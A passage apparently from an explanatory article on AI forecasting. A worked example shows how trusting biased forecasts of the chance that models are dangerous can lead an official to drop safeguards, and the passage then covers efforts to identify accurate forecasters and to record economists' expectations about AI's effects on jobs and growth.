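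| How she treats the forecasts | Which models get safeguards | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | All | 10 |
| Believes them | None | 12 |
| Doubles them | The riskier two thirds | 8 |

Without the forecasts, the official would give every model a 30% chance of being dangerous and require safeguards. If she believes the forecasts, every model's risk appears below her 25% threshold, so she drops the safeguards and her expected loss rises by 2. The forecasts do harm only because she trusts them and the bias moves the riskier models across her threshold. Persuading more officials to trust forecasts can therefore make decisions worse if nobody corrects the bias first.

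Once she learns from the documentation that the forecasts are half as high as they should be, she can double them, which reduces her expected loss from 12 to 8. Knowing about the error is worth 4 per model to her, twice what the corrected forecasts are worth compared with having no forecasts.

Correcting for forecasters' bias works only if the bias stays about the same and applies to the question the decision-maker is asking. Forecasters who underestimate AI's benchmark scores might still judge its dangers correctly, or even exaggerate them. If they correctly give a model a 15% chance of being dangerous, doubling that to 30% would lead her to pay 10 for safeguards that prevent an expected harm of only 6.

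Rosenberg thinks documenting the underestimates is useful, but he would rather be able to tell decision-makers which experts to trust, and his institute is trying to identify the best AI forecasters. Past accuracy may not settle the disagreements that matter most. In the first year's results from the annual survey, people who expected AGI before 2030 had predicted the next year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. This gave a funder little reason to prefer either group's advice, even though the two groups would advise very differently.

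A record of mistakes also takes time to build up, and it can improve only decisions that have not yet been made. Rosenberg wants to record what economists now expect AI to do to jobs and growth, because governments may soon spend many billions of dollars on policies that depend on those expectations. Officials can adjust most of that spending if an error becomes clear within two years, but if it takes a decade, most of the money will already have been spent, even though the record may be very accurate.
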